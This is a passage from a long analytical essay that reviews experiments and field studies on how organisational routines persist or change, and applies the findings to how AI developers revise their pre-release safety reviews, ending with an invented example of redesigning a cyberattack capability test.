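More surprisingly, the last column shows that the pairs that changed routes to suit the cards did no better than the pairs that ignored them. Egidi and Narduzzo's explanation is that flexible play is often ambiguous. Suppose the colour player swaps her card for the face-up one beside the target. Her partner can't tell whether she wanted the card she took, which would suggest the clubs route, or wanted to show him the card she put down, which would suggest the hearts route. A pair that always plays the clubs route often takes a longer route than necessary, but saves about as many moves by avoiding such misunderstandings.

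People may have a good reason to keep an outdated routine, because the coordination it provides can be worth more than a better fit. But the card players lose money from both bad routes and misunderstandings, and the same count of moves includes both. In a release review, the staff save time by keeping a familiar procedure, while the harm from a poor one may fall on people outside the company. The staff could therefore find the old routine worth keeping even if it did far more harm than good overall.

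In each of the eight pairs in the last row, one partner had discovered the second route, but the other kept playing the first. A tester who finds a better way to examine a model may likewise be unable to use it until the people who depend on her results also change what they do.

The contrast with Egidi's earlier experiment suggests that people become rigid when their practice is uniform. Few pairs used a single route when the deals varied, but nearly half did after uniform training. Other differences between the two experiments may also have contributed. If uniform practice does make people rigid, a developer that had reviewed several similar models in a row would be more likely to apply the same habits to a model that differed from them.

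Attanasi and colleagues had 480 people at a music festival in southern Italy play a version of the game in which one person takes both roles. Players had 25 minutes to complete up to 32 hands, and the best player in each group of 20 won €50. The first 16 hands all favoured the same route, and the rest were mixed. Among the people who got past the first 16 hands, 19% of those trained on the clubs route and 35% of those trained on the hearts route still used that route on at least three quarters of the mixed hands. Some persistence therefore occurs even without a partner. These shares are lower than in the two-player game, but the experiments define persistence differently, so the gap does not measure how much a partner adds.

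The festival experiment also has a weakness as a study of practised behaviour. Only about 10% of the participants used the right route on at least three quarters of their training hands, so most of the people who stuck to a route had not learned it very well. Among the well-trained participants, those who stuck to the route took about 28 seconds per hand, compared with 37 seconds for those who varied their play, and did not use significantly more moves.

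Attanasi and colleagues also changed the goal card with every hand for half the participants. Of these, 20% stuck to the trained route, compared with 32% of those whose goal card stayed the same. This fits the idea that variety makes people less rigid, but the researchers think it is more likely that the changing goal made the game too hard for many people to learn a route at all.

Rewards for speed seem to make people persist more with routines. Garapin and Hollard (1999), whose experiment Attanasi and colleagues summarise, paid some pairs for using little time and others for using few moves. The pairs paid for speed relied more on routines but did not perform better. If the same is true in a company, pressure to finish reviews faster would make reviewers rely more on familiar steps, even when they have reason to vary those steps for new models.

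### Missing what is rare

People who check for danger get less feedback than the card players did. They may also get worse at finding dangers simply because dangers are rare.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures, a rough imitation of baggage screening. The experimenters varied prevalence, the share of pictures that contained a tool:

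| Pictures containing a tool | Tools that searchers missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

If half of 1,000 pictures contained a tool, a searcher would miss 35 of the 500 tools. If only 1% did, she would miss 3 of 10. A manager who counted misses would think the search had improved, although the chance of missing each tool had more than quadrupled.

One explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, instead proposed that many of the misses were slips by people used to pressing "no". When they let searchers correct their last answer, the extra misses disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that in harder searches that were more like baggage screening, people still missed rare targets even when they could correct their answers. Slips therefore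 seem to explain only some of the effect.

Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, attributed the higher miss rate for rare targets mainly to searchers wanting more evidence before they reported one. The searchers could still tell suspicious pictures from harmless ones. Wanting more evidence is sensible if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, because most alarms at low prevalence would be false, but it is a bad adjustment if a miss leads to a death and a false alarm wastes a minute.

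Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped test cases into the normal work of radiologists screening for breast cancer, where few patients have the disease. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in these cases. When radiologists read the same cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%.

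Release reviewers who nearly always approve may likewise demand more evidence before they object, because each uneventful approval gives them a reason to expect that the next model will be fine too. The search experiments suggest that where people do the detecting, the detection rate $s$ may be lower when the share of dangerous models $p$ is low. In the worked example at the start, $s$ did not depend on $p$.

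The percentages should not be applied to executives' decisions about models, though. A searcher looks at hundreds or thousands of pictures for a few seconds each, while executives decide on a few models a year and have days or weeks for each, so they are unlikely to miss a danger by pressing a key too quickly. A fixed pass mark in an automated test also doesn't drop after a long run of harmless models. The closest parallel to the searcher is probably a person who reads large numbers of a model's answers to find a few alarming ones, or who decides whether an odd result justifies a delay.

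A developer cannot tell from the approval rate whether reviewers have become lenient, but it could find out by planting known dangerous answers among the ones its staff read. Wolfe and colleagues found that short periods of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped searchers keep a better standard when targets became rare again. Planted cases might do the same for reviewers, and would also let the developer estimate $s$ without waiting for an accident. They would only help with dangers the developer already knew how to plant.

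### The surgical checklist

The best-known evidence on whether a routine of checks prevents harm comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, staff confirm who the patient is and which part of the body they will operate on.

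*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared about 109,000 operations performed before 101 hospitals introduced the checklist with about 106,000 performed afterwards, and adjusted its rates for differences between patients.

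| | Before the checklist | After the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, Haynes and colleagues | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Deaths, Urbach and colleagues | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications, Haynes and colleagues | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Complications, Urbach and colleagues | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Deaths fell by almost half in the eight hospitals, while neither change in Ontario was statistically significant.

Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014) that the surgical checklist failed in Ontario because people did not really use it. Hospitals there reported using it in nearly all operations, but a completed form doesn't show that the team talked through the checks. For *Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (2012), Levy and colleagues watched 142 operations at a children's hospital whose records showed 100% compliance with the checks before the first cut. The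 teams did not complete every check in any of those operations, and on average they completed 4 of 13.

Van Klei and colleagues (2012) found a matching pattern in the records of about 25,000 patients at a Dutch hospital. Patients whose teams completed the whole checklist had less than half the odds of dying of patients treated before it was introduced, but there was no clear benefit when teams completed only part of it. This seems to support Leape, though some of the difference may reflect how ill the patients were, because a team may skip items when a patient is already in danger and there is no time.

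Alternatively, the eight-hospital study may have exaggerated the benefit. It did not track hospitals without the checklist over the same period, so some of the improvement may have come from other changes or from staff knowing that researchers were watching. In its four richer hospitals, which more closely resemble Ontario's, the death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, a drop that could be due to chance. Ontario's patients also had a lower risk to begin with, which left less room for improvement. The Ontario result is compatible with no reduction in the odds of death, but also with a reduction of up to about 20%.

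In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen and colleagues (2015) tested more conclusively whether the checklist can work. They introduced it in the departments of two Norwegian hospitals in random order, so that departments still waiting served as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Together, the studies make it likely that the checklist can prevent harm when teams carry it out properly, and that ordering hospitals to use it is much less certain to do so. It is unclear how much of Ontario's disappointing result was due to teams carrying out the checklist poorly, because nobody observed enough operations there to know.

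None of these researchers studied a checklist after the risks it was designed for had changed, but their work distinguishes the record of a routine from its protective effect. If a hospital can report nearly full compliance while its teams leave out most of the checks, a developer's completed review forms can't establish that its reviewers examined the model carefully. If the developer updates an outdated review by issuing a new form, its reviewers might still work as they did before.

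### Routines that help with a new task

Practice with a routine can also prepare people for change. Guo (2019), in *Organizational Routines and Adaptability*, began with the observation that other researchers had looked at how people change routines, but less at how routines change the people who use them. He interviewed 30 officers of the United States Marine Corps, an organisation that runs largely on standard procedures but constantly sends its members into unfamiliar situations. From the interviews he developed the following argument:

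1. A routine gives team members a structure in which they can see what each of them is good at.
2. The team builds up a transactive memory system, a shared knowledge of who knows what.
3. When the task changes, this knowledge still helps members decide whom to ask and who should do which part.

Guo tested the argument on 71 teams of three. He randomly assigned teams to do a cybersecurity task with or without a routine, then gave all of them a different cybersecurity task that the routine wasn't designed for. He reports that, as he had hypothesised, the teams with a routine developed stronger transactive memory, and that this improved their performance on the new task.

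The first part of this finding is stronger than the last because Guo randomly assigned which teams had a routine, but not which teams had a strong transactive memory. Something else that the routine gave a team might also have contributed to its later success. Guo also compared these teams with teams that had worked together without a routine, whereas a company with an outdated review is choosing between that review and a better one.

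Guo's result can be reconciled with the card games. Card players have little to discover about each other's skills, because the rules fix what each of them can do. They mostly learn a sequence of moves, which may stop fitting. Guo's teams could also learn about their members, and that knowledge remained useful. This agrees with Hauke and colleagues' simulation.

A developer that replaced all its reviewers along with the procedure would therefore lose the knowledge most likely to help with the new procedure. Nobody has tested this with release reviews, and reviewers who stay may also keep following the old sequence of steps.

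*A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* adds some evidence that even an individual's practised sequences are less rigid than Luchins's puzzles suggest. In two experiments, people adapted a routine procedure to changed circumstances "quite readily". The paper's computer model represents a procedure as goals with smaller actions beneath them, rather than as a chain in which each step triggers the next, so a person can keep the goal and replace one action. The model allows for adaptation to new procedures that are similar to the old ones. It offers less reassurance when the kind of risk changes, because the goal itself may then have to change.

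### Short tasks and shared rewards

The card sessions lasted 40 minutes or less, whereas people in a company may have used a routine for years. Longer practice could make the routine harder to give up, but it would also give people more chances to notice that it no longer fits. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

Low stakes are also hard to correct for. Somebody responsible for a dangerous product may search much harder for a better route than somebody who could lose only €50. But according to Gilbert, managers who feel threatened experiment less.

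In the card games, both players receive the same reward, so neither loses by changing to a better route. The games can show persistence due to memory or inattention, but they can't test the theory that a routine lasts because it is a truce between people with conflicting interests. An experimenter could come closer by paying one player for speed and the other for catching errors, letting them negotiate a procedure, and then changing the task so that careful checking takes longer. If pairs with opposed rewards kept the old procedure even after both players knew it had stopped working, while pairs with a shared reward dropped it, that would be evidence for a truce, though only between people who had just met.

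## Field studies of routines that outlasted their conditions

Field researchers can study people who have shared a routine for years and whose budgets, status or jobs depend on it. They can interview staff, sit in on meetings and read internal documents to establish the order of events, the reasons people gave and who argued with whom. They can't test what would have happened if a company's managers had acted differently. Most of the companies they have studied were at risk of losing business rather than injuring people.

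### Newspapers and the web

Clark Gilbert's study of newspapers, *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), began with two conflicting findings about how people respond to threats. Psychologists had found that people facing a loss take risks they would otherwise refuse, which suggests that a threatened company will act boldly. Other researchers had found that people under threat consider fewer options and leave decisions to those at the top, which suggests that the company will cling to what it knows. Gilbert argued that the same company could invest boldly, overcoming what he called *resource rigidity*, and still cling to its working methods, which he called *routine rigidity*.

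He compared eight newspaper organisations as they responded to digital publishing, drawing on interviews and company documents. In outline, events went like this:

1. While managers thought of the web as a sideline, they spent little on it.
2. Once they saw it as a threat to their main business, they committed much more money.
3. The same sense of threat made senior managers take decisions away from the people running the online business. They also allowed fewer experiments and relied more on the resources they already had.
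4. The newspapers ended up with well-funded websites that largely reproduced the printed paper.

It is not surprising that budgets changed first, because an executive can move a budget with one decision, while a routine changes only when many people change what they hand to one another. Gilbert's more interesting claim is that the alarm that prompted the spending also made the routines more rigid.

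If the same thing happened at an AI developer, executives alarmed by a new danger might double the testing budget but insist on approving every step themselves, and end up with twice as many of the old tests. Those tests may be unable to detect the new danger, so a larger safety budget is weak evidence that a review has adapted.

Gilbert's remedy was to put the new business in a separate unit. The parent company could stay worried enough to fund it, while the unit's managers treated the web as an opportunity and experimented. But the newspapers were not randomly assigned to this arrangement. Companies willing to give a unit autonomy may already have been more flexible, and eight cases are too few to rule that out.

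### Repeating the study in other industries

Lorenz Graf-Vlachy and his co-authors later repeated and extended Gilbert's work with case studies of German book retailers and European mobile telecoms companies. According to a summary by the business school ESCP, *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, they found that a single scale from "threat" to "opportunity" could not explain what the companies did. They replaced that scale with separate questions about whether managers expected to gain or lose from the change and how much control managers thought they had over it.

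The prospect of a loss led companies to change their investments, but only when managers felt a medium degree of control. A plausible reason is that managers who feel helpless see no point in spending, while those who feel fully in control see no need to. The prospect of a gain could also do so, provided that managers felt in control. These findings did not fully support either part of Gilbert's earlier claim that a sense of threat was both necessary and sufficient to get a company to change its investments.

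Gilbert's advice about separate units has better support. ESCP reports that such units developed their own identity and a sense of autonomy, which encouraged their members to experiment by making them see gains and feel in control. This fits Gilbert's account of why threatened managers experiment less, but the evidence comes from case studies with the same weakness as his.

Safety reviews differ from newspapers in ways that affect how far these findings apply. Newspaper managers could see advertisers leaving, and their own company bore the loss. Managers with an outdated safety review may neither see the harm nor suffer it, so they may never feel the threat that led newspapers to spend money. Centralised authority and fewer experiments can also be sensible when the product is dangerous. An executive who takes personal control of a release and forbids staff to try a risky model on customers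 may prevent an accident, but the same caution does harm if it stops staff from experimenting with the tests.

A separate unit is also harder to set up for a review than for a website. It could develop new tests away from the old routine, but the people who approve releases would still have to receive its results and know what to do with them.

### A price that everyone wanted to cut

The newspapers' managers had to work out what the web meant for them. Staff at a large American manufacturer of parts for maintaining machinery already agreed on what had changed and roughly how to respond, but they still fought over the response.

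*The Anatomy of a Price Cut* (Zbaracki, Levy and Bergen, 2007) describes the episode, which comes from a two-year study of how the company set prices. The researchers spent more than 720 hours in the field. They interviewed 27 people, some several times, attended pricing meetings, and read minutes, emails and discount requests.

The division in the study sold more than 8,000 products to about 1,400 customers. Under its pricing routine, the marketing department set list prices from July or August each year, and the sales force then negotiated discounts with individual customers. If a customer asked for better terms during the year, the salesperson proposed an adjustment, which head office had to approve. Head office was more involved in larger adjustments.

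This arrangement prevented conflict between marketing and sales because neither department had to accept the other's view of the market. Marketing studied the market as a whole and the firms that eventually used the parts. Sales dealt with the distributors who bought the parts for resale, one bid at a time. Each department largely ignored what the other knew, but together they covered most of what mattered. The researchers found no one who knew all the prices that the major customers paid.

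Then the company opened two new production facilities, which lowered the variable cost of one product line by 30%. Everyone agreed that the line was overpriced, that customers cared about the price and that competitors' products were hardly any different. A vice-president formed a team from both departments to decide how to cut the price, hoping to build a consensus. The team disagreed about almost everything else:

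| | Marketing | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | The firm that uses the parts | The distributor |
| Which price matters? | The published list price | The price after discounts |
| Who should pay less? | Everyone, so that the whole market notices | Distributors for whom the price decides the sale |
| How can the company get distributors to pass on the saving? | Publish it, so that users ask for it | Build it into discounts and growth programmes |
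| What is wrong with the other department? | It wants to look good by handing out discounts | It is too far from the market |

Marketing proposed cutting list prices by nearly a third. A pricing analyst said of one argument, "I thought they were going to throw punches." The team, which had more marketing people than salespeople, recommended a list-price cut over strong dissent. The vice-president accepted the recommendation, though he said he would probably not have chosen it himself, and list prices fell by about 25%. Salespeople kept calling it a mistake, but their director told the researchers there was no point in continuing to fight.

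Some of these disagreements, such as whether distributors respond to list prices, seem to be factual, but the company did not have the data to settle them. Zbaracki and colleagues point out that proposing to collect the data risked starting another dispute about how to analyse it. The departments' standing was also at stake. Marketing had been treating the sales force as an expense that the company might eliminate, so a salesperson who conceded that list prices mattered more than discounts would have weakened the case for his own job.

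### What the quarrel implies for revising a review

Zbaracki and Bergen concluded in *When Truces Collapse* (2010) that the truce holds when price changes are minor, because the two departments can keep their separate interpretations of the market. A major change exposes a hidden conflict over both information and interests. Nelson and Winter's theory of truces focuses mostly on interests, but the people at this company also saw different customers every day and drew different conclusions from them, so compensating the losing side would not have persuaded it that the winning side was right.

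Even if everyone agrees that a routine is out of date, they may not agree on a replacement. Suppose everyone involved in an AI developer's release review accepts that new models call for a stricter one. The safety team wants longer testing before release, but the product team wants an early release to a few closely monitored customers because it thinks real use reveals more than tests do. Under the old review, the testers tested and the product team chose the customers, so nobody had to decide which source of evidence counted for more. Under a stricter review they have to decide, and asking for more evidence may not help if they disagree about what counts as evidence.

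A company could prepare for such a dispute by agreeing beforehand who will decide it and allowing time for it. It could also try to avoid the dispute by revising the review in small steps, which took far less effort at the manufacturer. But each step may be chosen because it leaves out the divisive question, so after ten steps the review might look very different and still not address the new risk.

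The study covers only one company, and the researchers chose this episode because it was the most vivid they had, although they saw milder versions of the same conflict throughout the two years. They show that the conflict used up a great deal of time and goodwill, but not how much sooner the company would have cut its prices without the truce, or whether the sales force's plan would have worked better. The company did eventually cut its prices, so the truce here did not prevent a large change, but it made the change take more time and goodwill.

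The company also had help that a safety team may lack, because its costs had plainly fallen and distributors could say that its prices were too high. If nobody outside a review can tell that a test has stopped working, the people who would lose from renegotiating the truce can more easily leave it as it is.

### Histories of written rules

Case studies tend to follow dramatic events, so they can miss rules that nobody changed for decades. Written rules leave dated records, so researchers can track many at once and calculate how likely a rule is to be revised in a given year.

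*The Dynamics of Rules* (March, Schulz and Zhou, 2000) examines how rules changed over the history of Stanford University. It explains when an organisation creates, revises and removes rules by where it directs its attention, which may follow an outside event such as a new government regulation. On this account, a bad rule can survive because nobody has had a reason to look at it.

If attention is what matters, revising one rule could make others more or less likely to be revised. A committee that rewrites one rule may notice that the neighbouring rules no longer fit, or it may have no time left for them. A developer that overhauled its tests for cyberattacks could discover problems in its tests for biological weapons, or put off reviewing those tests for another year.

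Existing rules may also keep an organisation from writing new ones. Martin Schulz's *Limits to Bureaucratic Growth* (1998), another study of university rules, found that new rules appeared more slowly as the number of existing rules grew. One explanation is that organisations apply existing rules to problems that would otherwise have prompted new ones. This is efficient if the old rule handles the problem, but a developer might file a new danger under an old heading, such as "misuse", and never write the test it needs.

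*Impermanent institutionalization* (Schulz, 2003) describes opposing pressures on organisational rules. Organisations want lasting rules for reliability, legitimacy and efficiency, but growth and a changing environment create a need for timely revision. As a rule ages, its yearly chance of revision should fall if people come to take it for granted, but rise if it gradually stops fitting the world.

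Past revisions may also matter. Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett (1993), in *Resetting the Clock*, followed more than 1,000 Finnish newspapers and found that those that had made one kind of change were more likely to make the same kind again, though this effect faded with time. They studied changes to whole newspapers rather than single rules, but the same reasoning would apply to a committee that had just learned how to revise a rule.

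Such patterns are easy to misread, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that an organisation has 100 rules. Fifty concern contested matters, and each of these has a 40% chance of revision every year. The other fifty concern quiet matters, and each has a 5% chance. The chances never change, whatever a rule's age or history. Among the rules that nobody has revised since the count began, the expected share revised in each year is:

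| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share revised | 22.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% | 12.0% | 9.8% |

Contested rules are revised quickly, so the rules not yet revised are increasingly quiet ones. This makes rules seem harder to change as they age. It also makes one revision seem to increase the chance of another. With the same numbers, about 36% of the rules revised in the first year will be revised again in the second, compared with 18.5% of the others, because most of the revised rules were contested to begin with. To find out whether age or past revision matters, a researcher has to compare each rule with its own earlier history, or at least with equally contested rules.

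*Unspectacular Organizational Change in Normal Times*, which followed a German bank's rules over time, found that when a rule was changed less often, the need to suspend it increased. Small revisions seem to have kept rules usable, so a long period without them does not show that a rule is working well. The bank's experience with its metaroutines, the established procedures for making rules, also affected how often it changed or suspended rules. The history of those procedures may therefore matter as well as the history of the rule itself.

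A similar count for AI developers would be easy to make from the dates on their published policies, but it would record changes in the documents rather than in what reviewers do. It would also need the dates when the risks changed.

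## Field studies of routines revised while in use

Some organisations revise a routine while people are still relying on it. Researchers have watched this happen in student housing, car assembly, heart surgery and rubbish collection. Their accounts make it possible to check five plausible conditions for changing a routine without losing its coordinating role:

- The hand-offs between people stay fixed while the content of a step changes.
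- A separate routine governs revision.
- The people who perform the routine take part in revising it.
- They rehearse the new version before they rely on it.
- Somebody records the reason for each step.

The studies support some of these much better than others, and one of them not at all.

### A university's housing department

Feldman (2000), in *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change*, set out to learn why routines stay the same. She spent four years and roughly 1,750 hours in the housing department of a large American state university. Most of the routines she studied changed substantially during that time, although she had picked annual routines because she thought they would be the least likely to change.

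One routine was for moving 10,000 students into a dozen halls over a three-day weekend. Each hall used to organise its own arrivals, and some families sat in traffic for over an hour. A central administrator then arranged with the city police to make the streets outside the halls one-way. Each family had thirty minutes to unload, with help from student volunteers, before moving the car to a more distant car park. Families still arrived on the announced days and hall staff still received them, so the change disrupted nobody's plans. In later years the staff made further improvements, such as giving carpet sellers, who had been blocking the entrances, their own area.

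The traffic plan relied on the city being empty before Labor Day, the public holiday in early September. One year the athletic department, which had no part in the routine, scheduled a home football game for the Saturday on which students normally began to arrive, and the housing staff didn't know. They had to bring the move forward at short notice and organise activities to fill the extra days before classes.

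The hiring routine also kept its sequence of application, screening, interview and offer. The department hired about 350 students a year to live and work in the halls. Applicants used to apply to each hall separately and could receive several offers. Under the new routine, central administrators screened all applicants, the halls interviewed those who passed, and each successful applicant received one offer. Almost everyone had supported the change, including the building directors, who ran the halls.

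Central screening made the staff more alike. This pleased the central administrators, who could now train staff as specialists in problems such as eating disorders or alcohol abuse, but the building directors wanted teams as varied as the residents. One hall had earlier hired a well-known partygoer partly because he would get on with residents whom the other staff could not reach. After the change, some directors began to bypass the official process. The administrators and directors discovered their disagreement only when they saw the staff that the new routine selected.

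The specialists also changed who heard about a resident's problems. Before the change, a building director learned that somebody in the hall might have bulimia and organised information and support for the staff. After the change, a staff member with a similar suspicion told the hall's eating-disorder specialist, who consulted an outside expert. The building director heard nothing until the end of the year, when the student refused to move out. Everyone had passed the information on as the new routine required, but the routine no longer included telling the director. The staff's efforts had no visible effect on the student in either case, but in the second the director lost the chance to help the other residents, some of whom had become hostile.

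Feldman attributes continuous change to how people respond to the results of the last performance. They repair a routine that has gone wrong, expand it when it opens up new possibilities, and keep striving when it falls short of their ideals. All three responses require people to see the results, which is easier with a traffic jam than with a missed danger. Feldman adds that the routines she studied had long gaps between performances, that participants had considerable discretion, and that their superiors supported change. She expected routines without these advantages to be harder to change.

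### New models at a car plant

The housing staff had a year to prepare for each performance, while workers on a car assembly line have about a minute. Adler, Goldoftas and Levine (1999), in *Flexibility Versus Efficiency*, studied two model changes at NUMMI, a plant in California that Toyota ran as a joint venture with General Motors. The plant specified each assembly job in great detail. A new model therefore meant redesigning a large number of jobs that fitted closely together, but NUMMI seemed to be far better than the average plant at both ordinary production and changeovers. Adler and colleagues attribute this to four mechanisms:

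- *Metaroutines* gave staff a standard way of handling novelty. For instance, a set procedure for reviewing each changeover meant that staff did not have to work out afresh how to learn from it.
- *Job enrichment* added improvement to ordinary work. A worker who fitted the same part hundreds of times a day was also expected to look for a better way of fitting it. Suppliers contributed in the same way.
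- *Switching* gave the same people routine and non-routine tasks at different times. A worker might assemble cars for most of the week and then spend an hour in a problem-solving group.
- *Partitioning* gave the two kinds of task to different groups at the same time. A pilot team could prepare the jobs for the next model while everyone else went on building the current one.

Partitioning lets most people follow the old routine until the new one is ready, but the pilot team may lose touch with the work it is redesigning. Job enrichment avoids that problem but leaves people little time for more than small improvements. At an AI developer using partitioning, one group would build the next set of tests while another ran the current set on the model awaiting release. Under switching, the same testers would do both, building the new tests in time set aside between releases.

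Adler and colleagues stress that the mechanisms depended on training, trust and leadership. They chose a plant already known for its performance, so their study cannot show how often companies with similar metaroutines fail.

NUMMI's changeovers did not always protect its workers. *Ergonomics, Employee Involvement, and the Toyota Production System* (1997), by the same three researchers, examines the plant's introduction of a new car in 1993. Safety regulators cited the plant for paying too little attention during that changeover to ergonomics, the fit between a job and the worker's body. NUMMI was unusually good at revising its routines, but it had revised some of them in ways that could injure people. A metaroutine helps its users fix the problems they look for, and a strained wrist can take much longer to appear than a badly fitted door.

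### A new heart operation

Housing staff and car workers could keep many of their hand-offs, but surgical teams adopting a new heart operation in the 1990s could not. In the conventional operation, the surgeon opens the chest and clamps the aorta, the body's main artery, from outside. In the new one, the surgeon worked through a much smaller opening and blocked the aorta with a balloon threaded into it. The surgeon could not see or feel the balloon directly, so other team members had to follow it on monitors and speak up if something was wrong.

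Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano (*Disrupted Routines*, 2001) compared 16 hospitals that adopted this operation. They conducted 165 interviews and ranked the hospitals by how successfully they had introduced it, using clinical data on all 669 operations performed in the hospitals' first six months of using it. Surgeons had to shift from giving orders to working as members of the team. An earlier chapter, *Learning new technical and interpersonal routines in operating room teams* (Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano, 2000), identifies the precision of the conventional routine as a barrier to this shift, because the teams had coordinated so well under the old arrangement that they had to relearn how to work together.

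The more successful hospitals chose team members carefully, held practice sessions before the first patient, treated the early operations as trials, and discussed afterwards what to improve. Their teams had more psychological safety, meaning members felt able to speak up without being punished or humiliated. According to Edmondson and colleagues, this let nurses and technicians challenge a surgeon of much higher status.

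Edmondson (2003) explains in *Framing for Learning* that technologies of this kind are especially difficult because they disrupt how people or groups depend on one another. A surgeon who presents the operation as a technical skill he must master gives the rest of the team little reason to change what they say to him. If he tells them he can't do it without their information, speaking up becomes part of their job.

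The evidence has two weaknesses for the present question. Teams' willingness to speak up may have led to good results, but good early results may also have made teams more willing to speak up. And the ranking measured how well hospitals put the new operation into use, not whether it was safer for patients than the one it replaced, so a hospital that gave it up might have made the right choice.

### Two views of rubbish collection

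Breakdowns, staff illness and road closures often cause small disruptions to rubbish collection, yet households expect the truck on the usual day. Turner and Rindova (2012), in *A Balancing Act*, studied how six waste management organisations dealt with this. Staff used artefacts and their connections with colleagues to maintain two ostensive patterns at once, one of consistency and the other of flexibility in how they coordinated with each other. A crew could therefore change its order of work or cover for another crew while the service looked the same to households.

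Customers lacked those connections, and the organisations could not establish the same pair of patterns among them. Customers saw only the regular service and could come to expect more regularity than anyone had promised. For example, a household told to put its rubbish out by seven may notice that the truck never comes before ten and start putting it out at half past nine. The organisation then cannot change the route as freely as its instructions would allow.

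An executive who receives safety test results may be in the customer's position. If a familiar report arrives on the usual day, she can act on it without asking how the testers produced it, which is much of the point of a routine. But she may also fail to notice that they tested less than usual because a machine broke down. Unlike a household, which only needs its rubbish collected, an executive deciding on a release needs to know about any variation that makes the results less reliable.

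### Routines that other routines hold in place

People who perform a routine may be free to vary it but unable to change it permanently. Howard-Grenville (2005), in *The Persistence of Flexible Organizational Routines*, followed a planning routine called roadmapping at a high-tech manufacturer. Staff adapted it to the problem at hand, but the general routine persisted. She attributes this partly to the intentions and relative power of the people involved, and partly to how deeply a routine is embedded in the organisation's technology, coordination and culture. A deeply embedded routine is harder to change because changing it has consequences elsewhere.

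A release review could be embedded in all these ways. The test software may accept only certain kinds of model, the sales department may plan around the date of the decision, and the executives may trust only results given as a single number. A tester with a better method that takes longer and produces a written judgement would have to overcome all of this. Even if she used it once, for an unusual model, the old method might be used again in the next review.

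Supporters of a change can sometimes use these links to persuade others. Nigam, Huising and Golden (2016) studied how people in hospitals won support for changing a routine. Powerful members of a hospital may not realise how much a routine harms their own goals, because they see only some of its effects. Supporters can show them how it affects other routines they care about, or persuade them to adopt broader goals. A tester might persuade executives more easily by showing that a missed danger would force them to withdraw a product than by explaining the test's defects.

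### Frequent revision without adaptation

More recent research gives a reason to distrust revisions that leave too much of a routine in place. *Algorithmic Routines and Dynamic Inertia* (Omidvar, Safavi and Glaser, 2023) reconstructs how the credit rating agency Moody's changed its rating routine in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Moody's revised its models but failed to adapt to large changes in the market. Omidvar and colleagues call this dynamic inertia, because people's efforts to change a routine help to preserve it.

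They describe several ways in which this happened. Analysts revised the model within narrow limits, without rethinking the theory behind it. Assumptions about the model's input data became fixed. The agency relied on simulations of a future it could not know and divided the work among specialists. Each revision could look competent to the people who made it and still leave the main error uncorrected.

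This is a historical study of one well-known failure, and hindsight makes it easier to pick out the assumptions that mattered. It is still directly relevant to keeping hand-offs fixed. If a new test takes in the same data in the same form as the old one, colleagues can keep working as usual, but an outdated assumption about that data can also persist.

### Which conditions hold up

The field studies partly support the condition that hand-offs stay fixed. The housing department changed how families moved in but kept the days and places predictable, and waste collectors varied their work while keeping the service regular. In *Getting Ahead of Time*, Geiger, Danner-Schröder and Kremser (2021) found a related pattern among firefighters, who often cannot know how long a task will take. They coordinated by marking when one routine ended and the next began. But the surgical teams had to change who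 told what to whom, because the surgeon could no longer see what might go wrong. The condition should therefore be that an organisation keeps the hand-offs that still suit the danger and tells people in advance which ones will change. It should also find out who receives information informally, or it may cut somebody off, as the housing department did.

A separate routine for revising other routines helped NUMMI, but the housing department changed its routines a great deal without relying on one, so it isn't always necessary. A safety review probably needs one more than a housing department does, because failures in a safety review are harder to see.

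*Participation* has the broadest support. One building director found a better way to assess damage to rooms by having staff and students go through an inventory together before the students left. After four years all the directors used it, because it let them teach students to take responsibility instead of sending bills to their parents. The surgical teams and the car workers also helped to shape their new routines. But the building directors had supported the new hiring process too and later turned against parts of it, so people need to take part again after they have seen the first results.

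Rehearsal probably helped the surgical teams, but the hospitals that held practice sessions also did other things well, and 16 hospitals are too few to separate the effects. The housing department could hardly have rehearsed the arrival of 10,000 students. Rehearsal seems most useful when a revision changes the hand-offs and a mistake would be serious.

Recording the reason for each step does not belong on the list, because none of these researchers compared organisations that kept such records with organisations that did not. A record might help a newcomer recognise when a step has lost its purpose, but the building directors who improved the damage inspections knew the purpose from their own work.

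### Changing one test

In an invented example, a developer's release review takes three weeks. Testers receive the finished model on the first day and must send the result of a cyberattack test to a risk analyst by the end of the fifth day. The analyst combines it with other results for the executives. The test consists of written questions about breaking into computers. Because newer models can carry out long tasks by themselves, the testers want to replace the questions with a practical test in which the model tries to break into a simulated company network.

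The developer's procedure for revising tests names the manager who must approve the replacement, and the testers and the analyst design it together. They keep the finished model as the input, the fifth day as the deadline and the analyst as the recipient, so the executives and the sales department don't have to change anything.

The deadline turns out to matter a great deal. Each attempt takes eight hours, and the testers have two suitable machines, so they can make 30 attempts in five days if the machines run day and night. Suppose that a dangerous model breaks in on 2% of its attempts, that the attempts are independent, and that the testers raise the alarm after a single success. The chance of catching the model is

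$$1 - 0.98^{30} \approx 45\%$$

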